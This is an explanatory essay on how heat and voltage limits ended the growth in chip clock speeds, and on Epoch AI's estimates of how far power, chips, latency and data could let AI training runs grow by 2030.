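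The industry never followed the rule exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that chipmakers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems. After that, voltage fell roughly in line with transistor size, but designers doubled the frequency with each generation instead of raising it by the 40% the rule called for. Power per unit of area rose 30-fold from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, so chips already needed much of the available cooling before the rule itself failed.

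### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on at a *threshold voltage*, but a small current still leaks through below it. This leakage increases exponentially as designers lower the threshold. Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that the transistor's behaviour below the threshold does not scale down with its size, because it depends on temperature.

In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, raising the threshold voltage by 160 millivolts cuts leakage by a factor of 100, so every 80 millivolts makes a tenfold difference. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 volts multiplies leakage by about 18, and lowering it to 0.2 volts multiplies leakage by about 18 again. Earlier reductions did little harm because leakage started from almost nothing. By the early 2000s, leakage was a large part of a chip's power use.

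Designers could not keep the threshold voltage fixed and go on lowering the supply voltage, because a transistor switches slowly when the two are close together. From the 130-nanometre generation of about 2001, supply voltages fell slowly if at all. If voltage stays constant while everything else follows Dennard's rule, power per gate no longer falls. Twice as many gates fit into the same area, so heat per unit of area doubles with each generation. Even if clock speed is also held constant, heat per unit of area rises by 40% per generation.

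Transistors also leaked through their insulating layer. Keast (2006), in slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, blamed the stall in speed on this layer, which makers had stopped thinning in 2003 at about 1.2 nanometres, or three to four layers of molecules. Intel (2007) then introduced chips with a hafnium-based insulator. Intel (2001) had reported that a material of this type reduced leakage through the layer more than 10,000-fold in laboratory work. Clock speeds did not return to their earlier growth, which suggests that the threshold was the harder problem to solve.

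### What doubling the speed costs

A given chip generally needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, because its gates switch faster at higher voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to clock speed, doubling the clock speed multiplies power by 2² × 2 = 8.

By the same arithmetic, several slower processors, or *cores*, on one chip can do the same work as one fast core with less power. A core that runs at half the frequency and half the voltage uses ½ × (½)² = ⅛ of the power. Two of them perform as many operations per second as the original core and together use a quarter of its power.

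In practice, the two cores use more than a quarter of the original power, because the threshold voltage prevents designers from halving the supply voltage. If half the speed permits a voltage only 30% lower, they use 49%. They also take up twice the silicon and need some energy to divide the work and collect the results. The saving is still large, and silicon was getting steadily cheaper. Intel put the price of a transistor in its newest 2007 chips at about a millionth of the average price in 1968.

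Gelsinger also argued for multiple cores because, in Intel's experience, a core with twice the area delivered only about 1.4 times the performance, while two ordinary cores nearly doubled performance on work that could be divided between them.

### Forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 GHz

In 1989 Intel forecast that the processors of 2000 would run at more than 0.25 GHz. They reached 1.5 GHz, and Gelsinger cited this underestimate when he made his own "bold" prediction of 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. Around the same time, Bekker (2000) reported in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* that the company promised 10 GHz within five to ten years. Half a year later, Intel (2001) expected nearly 20 GHz by about 2007.

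The industry also published a joint roadmap that hundreds of engineers helped write. Its 2001 edition projected clock speeds of 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016, according to slides by Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group. The 1999 edition had made a more cautious projection of 4.15 GHz for 2005, the trade site Design & Reuse reported.

| Forecast | For the year | Predicted speed | Intel's fastest desktop chip that year |
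|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Roadmap, 1999 | 2005 | 4.15 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Intel, June 2001 | about 2007 | nearly 20 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| Gelsinger, February 2001 | 2010 | 20 to 30 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | under 5 GHz |

The older roadmap's forecast for 2005 was only 9% too high, so the forecasters did worse after updating on recent data, which had looked impressive. Markoff (2002), in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, reported that speeds were doubling in less than 18 months and that makers had shrunk one crucial part of the transistor to 90 nanometres, when the 1999 roadmap had expected 140 at best.

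The forecasters had also considered heat. Gelsinger's paper showed that power use would become "prohibitively large" if existing trends continued, and in his speech he said that nobody wanted to carry a laptop containing a nuclear reactor onto a plane, according to The Register (2001). In November 2001 Intel named power, heat and leakage as the main obstacles and set a goal of increasing speed tenfold without using more power. Its engineers had identified the right constraint but assumed they could remove it.

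In May 2004 Intel acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall". It abandoned two high-frequency designs, Tejas and Jayhawk, and broke up one of its most advanced design groups, according to a New York Times report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004). It planned to put several processors on one chip instead, as some of its rivals were already doing. Later that year it cancelled a 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4 and announced a 3.8 GHz one with more on-chip memory, according to the news story *Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel*.

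The roadmap took much longer to change. Its 2001 edition forecast that speeds would grow 17% a year, in line with device performance. The roadmap cut this to 8% in 2007, and by 2013 Kahng thought 4% likely. He explains in a footnote that speeds were already flattening in 2007, but the roadmap still forecast growth for fear that a forecast of zero would stall innovation in other kinds of chips. The industry used the roadmap to set research targets, so its numbers are poor evidence of what the forecasters really expected.

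### How heat set the ceiling

Transistors can switch far faster than any processor runs. Intel's *From Rock ’n’ Roll to Hafnium* gives a rate of 300 billion times a second for the company's 2007 transistors, about 100 times the clock speed of the processors built from them. Another Intel document from that year gives a rate of more than a trillion times a second for an older chip's transistors. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are far above processor clock speeds.

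Heat doesn't explain the whole gap, since signals must also pass through a chain of gates and the wires between them in each clock cycle. Larger circuits provide better evidence. Markoff described an Intel test module, similar to part of the Pentium 4, that ran at 10 GHz at room temperature in 2002. In 2024 hobbyists cooled an Intel desktop chip with liquid helium and got it past 9 GHz, about 1.5 times its normal maximum. Extreme cold also improves the transistors themselves, so better cooling at ordinary temperatures would increase speed by less.

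The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) calls 130 watts per chip the physical limit for air cooling. Kahng calls the same 130 watts a "market-driven" limit, and later products support him: Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and is available in air-cooled servers. Those servers are too loud and expensive for almost all desktop buyers. The limit on desktop chips came from what buyers would accept in price, noise and size. Chips could physically have drawn more power, and they still used far more energy per operation than Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information.

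Under the marginal rule, the benefit of extra speed matters as much as the energy it takes, and extra speed was bringing less benefit while taking more energy. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that, for a simple gate, a small further gain in speed took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Main memory had barely become quicker to respond, so a faster clock would have made the processor spend more cycles waiting for data. According to Gelsinger, waiting for one item from memory had once taken the time of a few instructions and now took the time of hundreds.

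### Transistor counts and AI chips

*Moore's law* is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, now usually given as two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, and its newest chips in November 2007 had 820 million. The number therefore doubled every 1.95 years on average, close to the 1.96 years that Gelsinger had calculated before clock speeds stalled. Gelsinger's other forecast for 2010, a processor with a billion transistors, came true early.

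The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard's rule, because the extra transistors would have melted the chip. This is convincing for the decades when designers made each generation of chips run faster. But transistor counts kept rising after voltage stopped falling. Designers held the clock speed down, switched off idle parts of the chip, and gave much of the new space to memory, which by Gelsinger's estimate uses about a tenth of the power of logic circuits.

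AI chips rely heavily on this approach. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and nearly 17,000 simple arithmetic cores, and runs at just under 2 GHz, slower than the desktop chip Intel was selling in early 2002. Its transistor count implies a doubling about every 2.2 years since 2007, achieved partly by using a much larger piece of silicon. Neural network arithmetic is mostly multiplications that don't depend on one another, so thousands of slow cores suit it well. In 2001, Gelsinger had recommended similar special-purpose parallel hardware for tasks such as speech recognition and computer vision.

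### Predictions that Moore's law would end

In the 1970s, Moore himself forecast a slowdown. He had first observed a doubling every 12 months and expected it to take 24 months in the 1980s, which was about right. Many later warnings of a complete halt were premature, often because engineers changed the transistor's materials or shape. For example, Keast's 2006 slide about the insulating layer was headed "Moore's Law in Trouble", but that same year Intel showed a test chip with more than a billion transistors and reported that density was still doubling every two years.

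Some of these disputes arise because people are talking about different measures. In 2004, IBM's chief chip technologist, Bernard Meyerson, said that "classical scaling is dead", as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*. He was talking about making chips faster by shrinking them, and he was correct. A conference paper described by the CCC Blog (2011) forecast that by 2024, power limits would leave the performance of multicore chips 24-fold short of what people expected from Moore's law. That could happen even if transistor counts kept doubling on schedule.

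In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, and within a week Gelsinger, by then the head of Intel, called it alive and well. Huang meant that performance was no longer getting cheaper at the old rate. Gelsinger was defending the growth in transistor counts, though at the end of 2023 he conceded that a doubling now took closer to three years. A transistor can't be smaller than its atoms, so shrinking must eventually end. The failed predictions show that engineers had more room left than the forecasters thought, but they are little help in estimating how much remains.

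### Work that has to be done in sequence

A faster clock speeds up almost any program that isn't waiting for memory, but more cores help only if programmers can divide the work. The National Research Council warned that the move to multiple cores would succeed only with suitable software. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years before it slowed, and users had benefited without rewriting their programs.

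The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the difficulty in 1967. If a share p of a program can be divided among n cores and the rest has to run in sequence, *Amdahl's law* gives the gain in speed as

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

A job that needs 100 hours on one core, 90 of which can be divided among cores, takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours on ten cores. One core with ten times the speed would finish it in 10 hours. A hundred cores would take 10.9 hours. Adding cores can never bring the time below 10 hours, so the speedup cannot exceed tenfold.

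Larger problems are often less constrained by the work that can't be divided among processors, because the divisible work grows faster than the rest. AI training has benefited greatly, since most of its arithmetic divides well. But each training step can start only after the previous one finishes, which limits how much a developer can compute in a given time.

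## The largest AI training run possible by 2030

Training a larger AI model takes more chips, electricity and data, and usually more time. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a report Epoch AI published in August 2024, estimated that these resources would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 from 2019.

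### Taking the lowest of several limits

For each input, Epoch AI estimated how much would exist in 2030, what share one developer could put into a single training run, and how many FLOP that share would support. It then applied the minimum rule, so the input that supports the fewest FLOP sets the ceiling. In the table, GW stands for gigawatt, which is a billion watts or roughly the output of one nuclear reactor, and an H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

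| Constraint | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency (unavoidable delays between steps) | up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

These are 80% intervals, so the researchers thought there was about a 10% chance that the true value was below each range and a 10% chance that it was above. They also estimated the limit set by training data, which had the widest range.

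The two rows for power are an exception to the rule because a developer can train either on one campus or across several sites. The model behind the forecast therefore uses the higher of those two limits. It uses the lower limit for things a developer must have together, such as power and chips. Training across several sites also requires fast connections between them, so the limit for that option is the lower of its power and connection limits.

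The existing trend also leads to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest well-documented run of 2024 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of growth at 4.1 times a year gives 1.8 × 10²⁹. In effect, Epoch AI tested whether supplies would let the trend continue and found that they would, though power would probably become the limit first, followed by chips.

### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100s. Each chip draws 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip:

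16,000 × 1,700 W = 27 MW

A run on trend in 2030 would be 5,000 times as large. If nothing else changed, it would need 136 GW, more than a quarter of the average electricity output of the United States in 2023. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this:

- Chips would become about 4 times as energy-efficient, at the historical rate of 28% a year.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but need about half the energy.
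- Training would last 3 times as long, which spreads the same work over more days.

Together these reduce the power the run needs by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. It therefore needs 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 208, times as much power as the Llama run. That is 5.7 GW, which the report rounds to 6.

The assumption about longer training is the weakest of the three. Longer training lowers the power a site must supply at any moment but saves no energy, and developers want to release models quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, mentions reports that training runs had stabilised at around two months. If runs still last 72 days, as Llama's did, the saving in power is only 8-fold and the same calculation gives 17 GW.

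### Where the electricity would come from

A 5 GW campus would draw as much power as the combined 2024 capacity of the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but one for 5 GW would be hard to find. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania, but two other utilities were trying to limit it to 300 MW. Even with 5 GW, a training run would have to last 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In 100 days it would reach about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

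Spreading a training run over several sites gives it access to more power. Epoch AI put the capacity of US data centres at 40 GW in 2024 and expected growth of about 15% a year, to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied developer might have a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, which would give the run about 8 GW.

This estimate is sensitive to the assumed growth rate because the 30 GW is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead, it would reach only 71 GW. AI would then have 11 GW, and a single run about 3 GW. At 20% a year, AI would have 59 GW and a single run about 15 GW. Epoch AI considered annual growth of anything from 10% to 30% achievable, which largely explains why its range for a single run is 2 to 45 GW.

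Distance between sites is less of a problem. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre around the main US data-centre regions, and each update to the model requires two trips. At that rate, a developer could make 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The amount of data in each update sets a lower limit. With one 2024-model network switch on each connection, the largest run would be only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The researchers expected developers to install 8 to 32 faster switches per connection, which would raise the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

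Cost would not be much of an obstacle to building more power plants. A gas plant costs roughly $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon, while enough H100s to use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. The plants and electricity together would add around 20% to the cost of the chips. By 2030 this would rise to 40%, because computing power gets cheaper faster than it gets more energy-efficient.

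Money can't easily shorten the ten years or so it takes to build new transmission lines, so Epoch AI assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. The power range describes what the industry expected to build, and a developer or government willing to plan several years ahead could exceed it. Power was the tightest constraint in the forecast, but Epoch AI thought it might be easier to relax than the supply of chips, which depends on a few companies with highly specialised factories.

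### Chips, and one developer's share of them

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 16 million H100 equivalents working for six months at 40% of their rated speed. In 2024, chip production was limited by shortages of *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and of *packaging*, the step that joins the two. Silicon was not scarce, since the two million H100s that Nvidia might ship that year would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

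Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow between 30% and 100% a year, in line with growth in packaging and memory production. Its median estimate was that a single developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If TSMC used its most advanced production lines only for AI chips, and packaging and memory kept up, the limit would be about ten times as high.

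Both the chip and the power estimates depend on how much of the total one run can use. Epoch AI's central figure was 26%, with a range of 16% to 40%, assuming a developer would use 80% of its chips for training. Later evidence makes that assumption look high. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that large developers had been using 60 to 80% of the compute they split between training and use to run models for users. It also estimates that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed AI computing power while it lasts.

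That leaves room for runs to grow faster than the total supply, but not indefinitely. Installed computing power has been growing 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. For the largest run to grow 1,000-fold over the same period, its share of that power has to rise about 15-fold, to 39%. If training also lasts twice as long, a share of 19% is enough. To continue the trend to 2030, developers would therefore have to concentrate far more of the world's chips on single runs than they did in 2025, leaving a smaller share for their customers and their own experiments.

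### The time that sequential steps take

Developers divide training data into batches. Thousands of chips can process the examples in one batch at the same time, but the next batch has to wait until the model has updated its parameters. Each batch also has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. The training time T therefore can't be shorter than

T = t × L × D/B

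where t is the minimum delay per layer, L is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens and B is the number of tokens in a batch. More chips reduce the work each chip does, but they don't remove the delays.

A common rule for using compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 700 trillion parameters would train on 14 quadrillion tokens. At 60 million tokens per batch, this would take about 230 million batches. Based on past models, one this size would have around 900 layers. At 120 microseconds per layer, each batch would take about a tenth of a second, and the whole run would take between nine and ten months. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly the largest model a developer could train in nine months, using a total of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

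This example assumes that only chips in the same server have to exchange results for each layer. In a very large run, chips in different servers would also have to exchange results. Epoch AI estimated the delay in such a cluster at about 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Developers can use larger batches to reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. Each batch provides an estimate of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more examples improves that estimate, so the model needs fewer updates. Beyond the *critical batch size*, the estimate is already good and further examples add little. The figure of 60 million tokens comes from speculation about how OpenAI trained GPT-4, and nobody knows how far larger models could raise it. Under the formula above, doubling the batch size (or halving the delay) roughly triples the largest possible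 run.

Latency was the loosest of the constraints, with a limit between 15 and 500 times the size forecast for 2030. Still, if training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach the bottom of that range only about two years after 2030, and the top after about four and a half. Engineers could raise the limit with more direct connections between chips, larger servers or models with fewer layers.

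### Several uncertain limits at once

The forecast of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is the logarithmic midpoint of the range for power, the constraint with the lowest midpoint. But when several limits are uncertain, the lowest of them will on average be lower than the lowest midpoint.

A small example shows why. Suppose that power and chips each allow a run of either 1 or 3 units, with equal probability, and that neither affects the other. Each allows 2 units on average. There are four equally likely combinations:

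| Power allows | Chips allow | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The largest run averages 1.5 units, even though each constraint alone would allow an average of 2. With four such constraints, the average falls to 1.125, because the run can reach 3 only if all four allow it.

The same effect applies to the 2030 forecast. If each range describes a bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 50% chance that the power supply allows a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and about an 80% chance that the chip supply does. If the two are independent, the chance that both allow it is about 40%. Adding the limit from training data lowers this to about a third. However the constraints are related, the chance can't exceed the roughly 50% for power alone. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's description of such runs as likely to be feasible.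 In the forecast's defence, Epoch AI deliberately left out some ways around the limits, such as an exceptional programme of power-plant construction.

Constraints can also share causes. A boom in AI investment would pay for both chips and power plants, so the two would tend to be plentiful or scarce together. If power and chips in the small example always turned out the same, the largest run would average 2 units again. Epoch AI's model includes this effect as a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production. But when both inputs are scarce, relieving only one shortage doesn't make a larger run possible.

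One of the model's other correlations seems to have the wrong sign. It links faster growth in power to longer training runs, but the stated reason is that developers would train for longer if power were scarce. The published sign tends to pair scarce power with short runs and plentiful power with long ones, which makes the range wider than it should be.

These figures can show that supplies leave room for training runs to keep growing, but not that they will keep growing. Epoch AI estimated that the chips for such a run would cost around $200 billion, and largely did not analyze whether anyone would pay that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which relies on the forecast, acknowledges that it provides no evidence that developers will spend that much.

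### Later forecasts of power demand

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reaches a similar result by a different method, extending past trends and looking for reasons they might break. If the trends hold, training the largest models of 2030 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times the compute used for the leading models of 2025, and about 10 GW of power. The report finds no single compelling obstacle, but allows that runs beyond a few gigawatts might prove logistically impossible by 2030. It treats investment as the largest uncertainty.

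That is half the compute of the 2024 forecast and nearly twice the power. The difference in training time could explain this. The 2024 forecast was based on a run of about seven months, and a two-month run needs more than three times the power to do the same amount of computation.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) examines the power question in more detail. EPRI is a research institute for the electricity industry, and it wrote the paper with Epoch AI. The calculation uses annual growth rates:

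growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

In the past, compute grew 4-fold a year, duration 1.26-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold. These rates imply that power grew about 2.27-fold a year, close to what the researchers observed. Through 2030, they assumed that compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, duration by 10 to 20% and efficiency by 33 to 52%. On these assumptions, power grows between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold a year, and the largest runs go from about 100 MW in early 2025 to between 4 and 16 GW by 2030.

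EPRI points out that the three rates affect one another. More efficient chips might lead developers to train larger models instead of using less power. If competition keeps runs short, developers might accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. More importantly, 4 to 16 GW is an estimate of demand. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI says it did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and warns that the upper end might not be feasible.

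In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 GW of power. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, raised the estimate to 4 to 16 GW. Both editions concluded that energy would probably not stop compute from growing before 2030.

| Forecast for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Power |
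|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 6 GW |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | – | 1 to 5 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | – | 4 to 16 GW |
| Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, 2025 | 10²⁹ | about 10 GW |

For the 2026 edition, that conclusion depends on a judgement that US construction can probably support runs of about 10 GW. But the trend would require 4 to 16 GW, a range that includes 10 GW. If that range is an 80% interval with a bell shape on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-three chance that the trend would require more than 10 GW. Calling energy an unlikely obstacle is still reasonable, but the margin is much thinner than under the earlier estimate of 1 to 5 GW.

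Bengio and colleagues also give two different figures for growth in training compute by 2030, 125-fold in their key points and about 3,000-fold in the main text. They appear to have compounded the same fivefold annual growth over different periods, since it gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, 125-fold growth would reach about 10²⁸ and 3,000-fold growth about 3 × 10²⁹. Only the larger figure is near the limits that Epoch AI calculated.

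Epoch AI produced or co-wrote three of the four forecasts in the table, and most of the reasoning starts from the same growth in training compute, so the forecasts do not independently confirm one another. If that growth slows, they will all be too high.

### What developers had built by 2026

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is the best public check on the compute trend. EPRI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times as much as GPT-4 two years earlier, or slightly more than fourfold growth a year. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 500 times as much compute as Grok 3. At 4.2-fold growth a year, the largest run would reach that size in mid-2029.

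Outsiders can estimate a run like this if they know roughly how many chips a developer used and for how long. xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s, possibly for around 120 days. If each chip averaged 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total comes to 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The site could draw about 150 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip, reasonably close to the 1,700 watts in the 2024 calculation.

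For many closed models, developers don't disclose enough to make even this rough estimate. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues could say only that the largest runs had likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that Grok 3 had probably passed a year earlier. The newest model also isn't necessarily the largest, as GPT-5 suggests. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say with confidence whether the largest runs have stayed on trend.

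Data centres are easier to observe, because they need land, permits and grid connections. In 2025 OpenAI was planning a 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, which would hold 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips in 2026. Meta was planning a site of more than 2 GW in Louisiana. Both would fall within Epoch AI's range for a single campus in 2030. But a large site doesn't guarantee a large training run, because the owner can also use it for experiments or to serve customers.

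Connecting these sites to the grid has been a problem. xAI's data centre in Memphis accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand when it had 100,000 chips. The company then doubled the number of chips and ran gas generators on site while it waited for a 300 MW grid supply. EPRI reports that a significant number of data centres are developing some or all of their own power supply. It expects the grid to be able to support the industry's growth but calls timing a major challenge.

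Forecasts of data centres' total electricity demand have also risen. Blanford's *Powering Intelligence* projects that data centres will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%. This is about 60% more than EPRI projected in 2024. In Virginia the share would reach 39–57%. To reach the national range from 4.5% in five years, data centres' electricity use would have to grow by 15–30% a year, even if total US electricity use stayed the same. Epoch AI's central assumption of 15% is now at the low end of that range. Faster growth would leave more power for AI if utilities can deliver it.

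In 2024, makers of high-bandwidth memory had already sold nearly all they could produce until 2026. They were increasing output largely by converting ordinary memory capacity. This is fast, but it leaves less memory for other products and works only while there is capacity left to convert. Bengio and colleagues note that component shortages sometimes delay chip production and that a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. They still expect chips to allow a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, or 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about twice Epoch AI's median estimate from 2024.

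### Whether scaling needs repeated efficiency doublings

If the supply of power eventually levels off, further growth will have to come from more computation per unit of energy. Lu argues that efficiency has to keep doubling because the energy a run needs is its compute divided by its efficiency. A developer with a fixed annual budget of power and hardware can therefore increase its compute only slowly unless efficiency improves.

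If efficiency doubles β times a year and the physical budget stays constant, the total compute after t years, relative to the start, is

1 + (2^(βt) − 1) ÷ (β ln 2)

The table applies this over ten years, with Lu's illustrative scaling exponent of 0.063.

| Efficiency doubles | Total compute, relative to the start | Excess loss falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11 | 14% |
| Every two years | 90 | 25% |
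| Every 16 months | 347 | 31% |

AI budgets have been growing rapidly, and Epoch AI's power calculation shows how much of the planned growth in compute depends on that. A 5,000-fold increase in compute is about 12.3 doublings. Better chips and lower precision supply 3 of them, longer training supplies 1.6, and drawing more power supplies the other 7.7. Lu accepts that larger clusters and power budgets can contribute, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Efficiency matters a great deal when the budget is fixed, but most of the growth in these forecasts until 2030 comes from building and powering more chips. Repeated efficiency doublings become essential only once that expansion slows.

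If power for the largest run stopped growing at 10 GW and training got no longer, training compute would still grow, but much more slowly. With chip efficiency improving by 33 to 52% a year, as in EPRI's forecast, a tenfold increase in compute would take five and a half to eight years, compared with about 19 months at the recent rate of growth. The 52% rate includes a one-time gain from switching to 8-bit numbers, and developers can't keep halving the number of bits.

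Better algorithms could make up part of the difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* estimates that they double effective compute every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold increase a year. With the chip improvements, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year without additional power, compared with about twelvefold if training compute kept growing at its recent pace. But the paper's forecast that algorithms will keep improving at this rate assumes that compute and data keep growing too. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this assumption matters.

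## Whether AI developers run out of training data

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast listed data, along with power and chips, as an input that could limit training in 2030. Language models learn mainly from human-written text. The stock of this text grows by a few percent a year, while the largest training datasets were growing by more than 50% a year in 2022. If these rates continue, developers will eventually use all of it. Researchers at Epoch AI have twice estimated when this would happen, and the first estimated date has passed.

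### The forecasts of 2022 and 2024

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) made the first forecast in *Will we run out of data?*. They focused on high-quality text, meaning text that had already passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper or upvotes for a web page. They estimated how much text existed in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, assumed that these sources make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset, and arrived at a total of about 9 trillion words.

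*Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) summarized two projections of data use. One extended the past growth of datasets, and the other estimated how much data would suit the compute that developers were likely to have. Both gave 2024 as the median year in which high-quality text would run out, with 90% intervals that ended in 2025. Lower-quality text would last until 2032 or 2040, depending on the method. The summary was much less alarming about the consequences. A poll of Epoch AI staff put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%.

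In a revised forecast, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines can reach, holds about 500 trillion tokens of public text. After adjusting for quality and for training on the same text several times, they estimated an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

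Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, attributes the four-year shift to two findings that raised the estimate of how much existing text is usable. Later research found that carefully filtered web text can train models better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Experiments also showed that models can learn from the same text more than once, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

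### How the need for data grows with compute

Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, for N parameters and D tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, this gives

D = √(20 × C/6)

The need for data therefore grows with the square root of compute.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 trillion |
| Grok 3 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 37 trillion |
| Run that uses up the text stock in the 2024 forecast | 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion |
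| Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion |

The last run takes 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 but only 100 times as much data. When compute grows fourfold a year, the amount of data needed doubles each year.

Developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run. This *overtraining* uses fewer parameters and more data for the same compute. Meta trained Llama 3 70B at about ten times the usual ratio. Overtraining by a factor of five multiplies the need for data by √5, or about 2.2, and would bring the median date forward to 2027.

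A developer short of data can keep enlarging the model while the dataset stays the same. In Epoch AI's simple model of scaling, this can improve performance as much as up to 100 times more compute would if the model and dataset grew together. The gains then level off, because a larger model doesn't reduce the part of the loss caused by too little data.

### Why the estimate for 2030 is so wide

In its August 2024 report on scaling, Epoch AI counted images, video and audio as well as text. It estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Compute grows with the square of the data, so the 50-fold range in tokens becomes a roughly 2,500-fold range in the size of the run.

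Epoch AI illustrates the high end of the data supply by multiplying generous assumptions. It starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of web text and adds a combined 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, which makes 6 quadrillion. Doubling this for growth by 2030, discarding 80% as poor quality and training on the rest ten times gives 24 quadrillion. Lower values at two or three of these steps would make the result far smaller.

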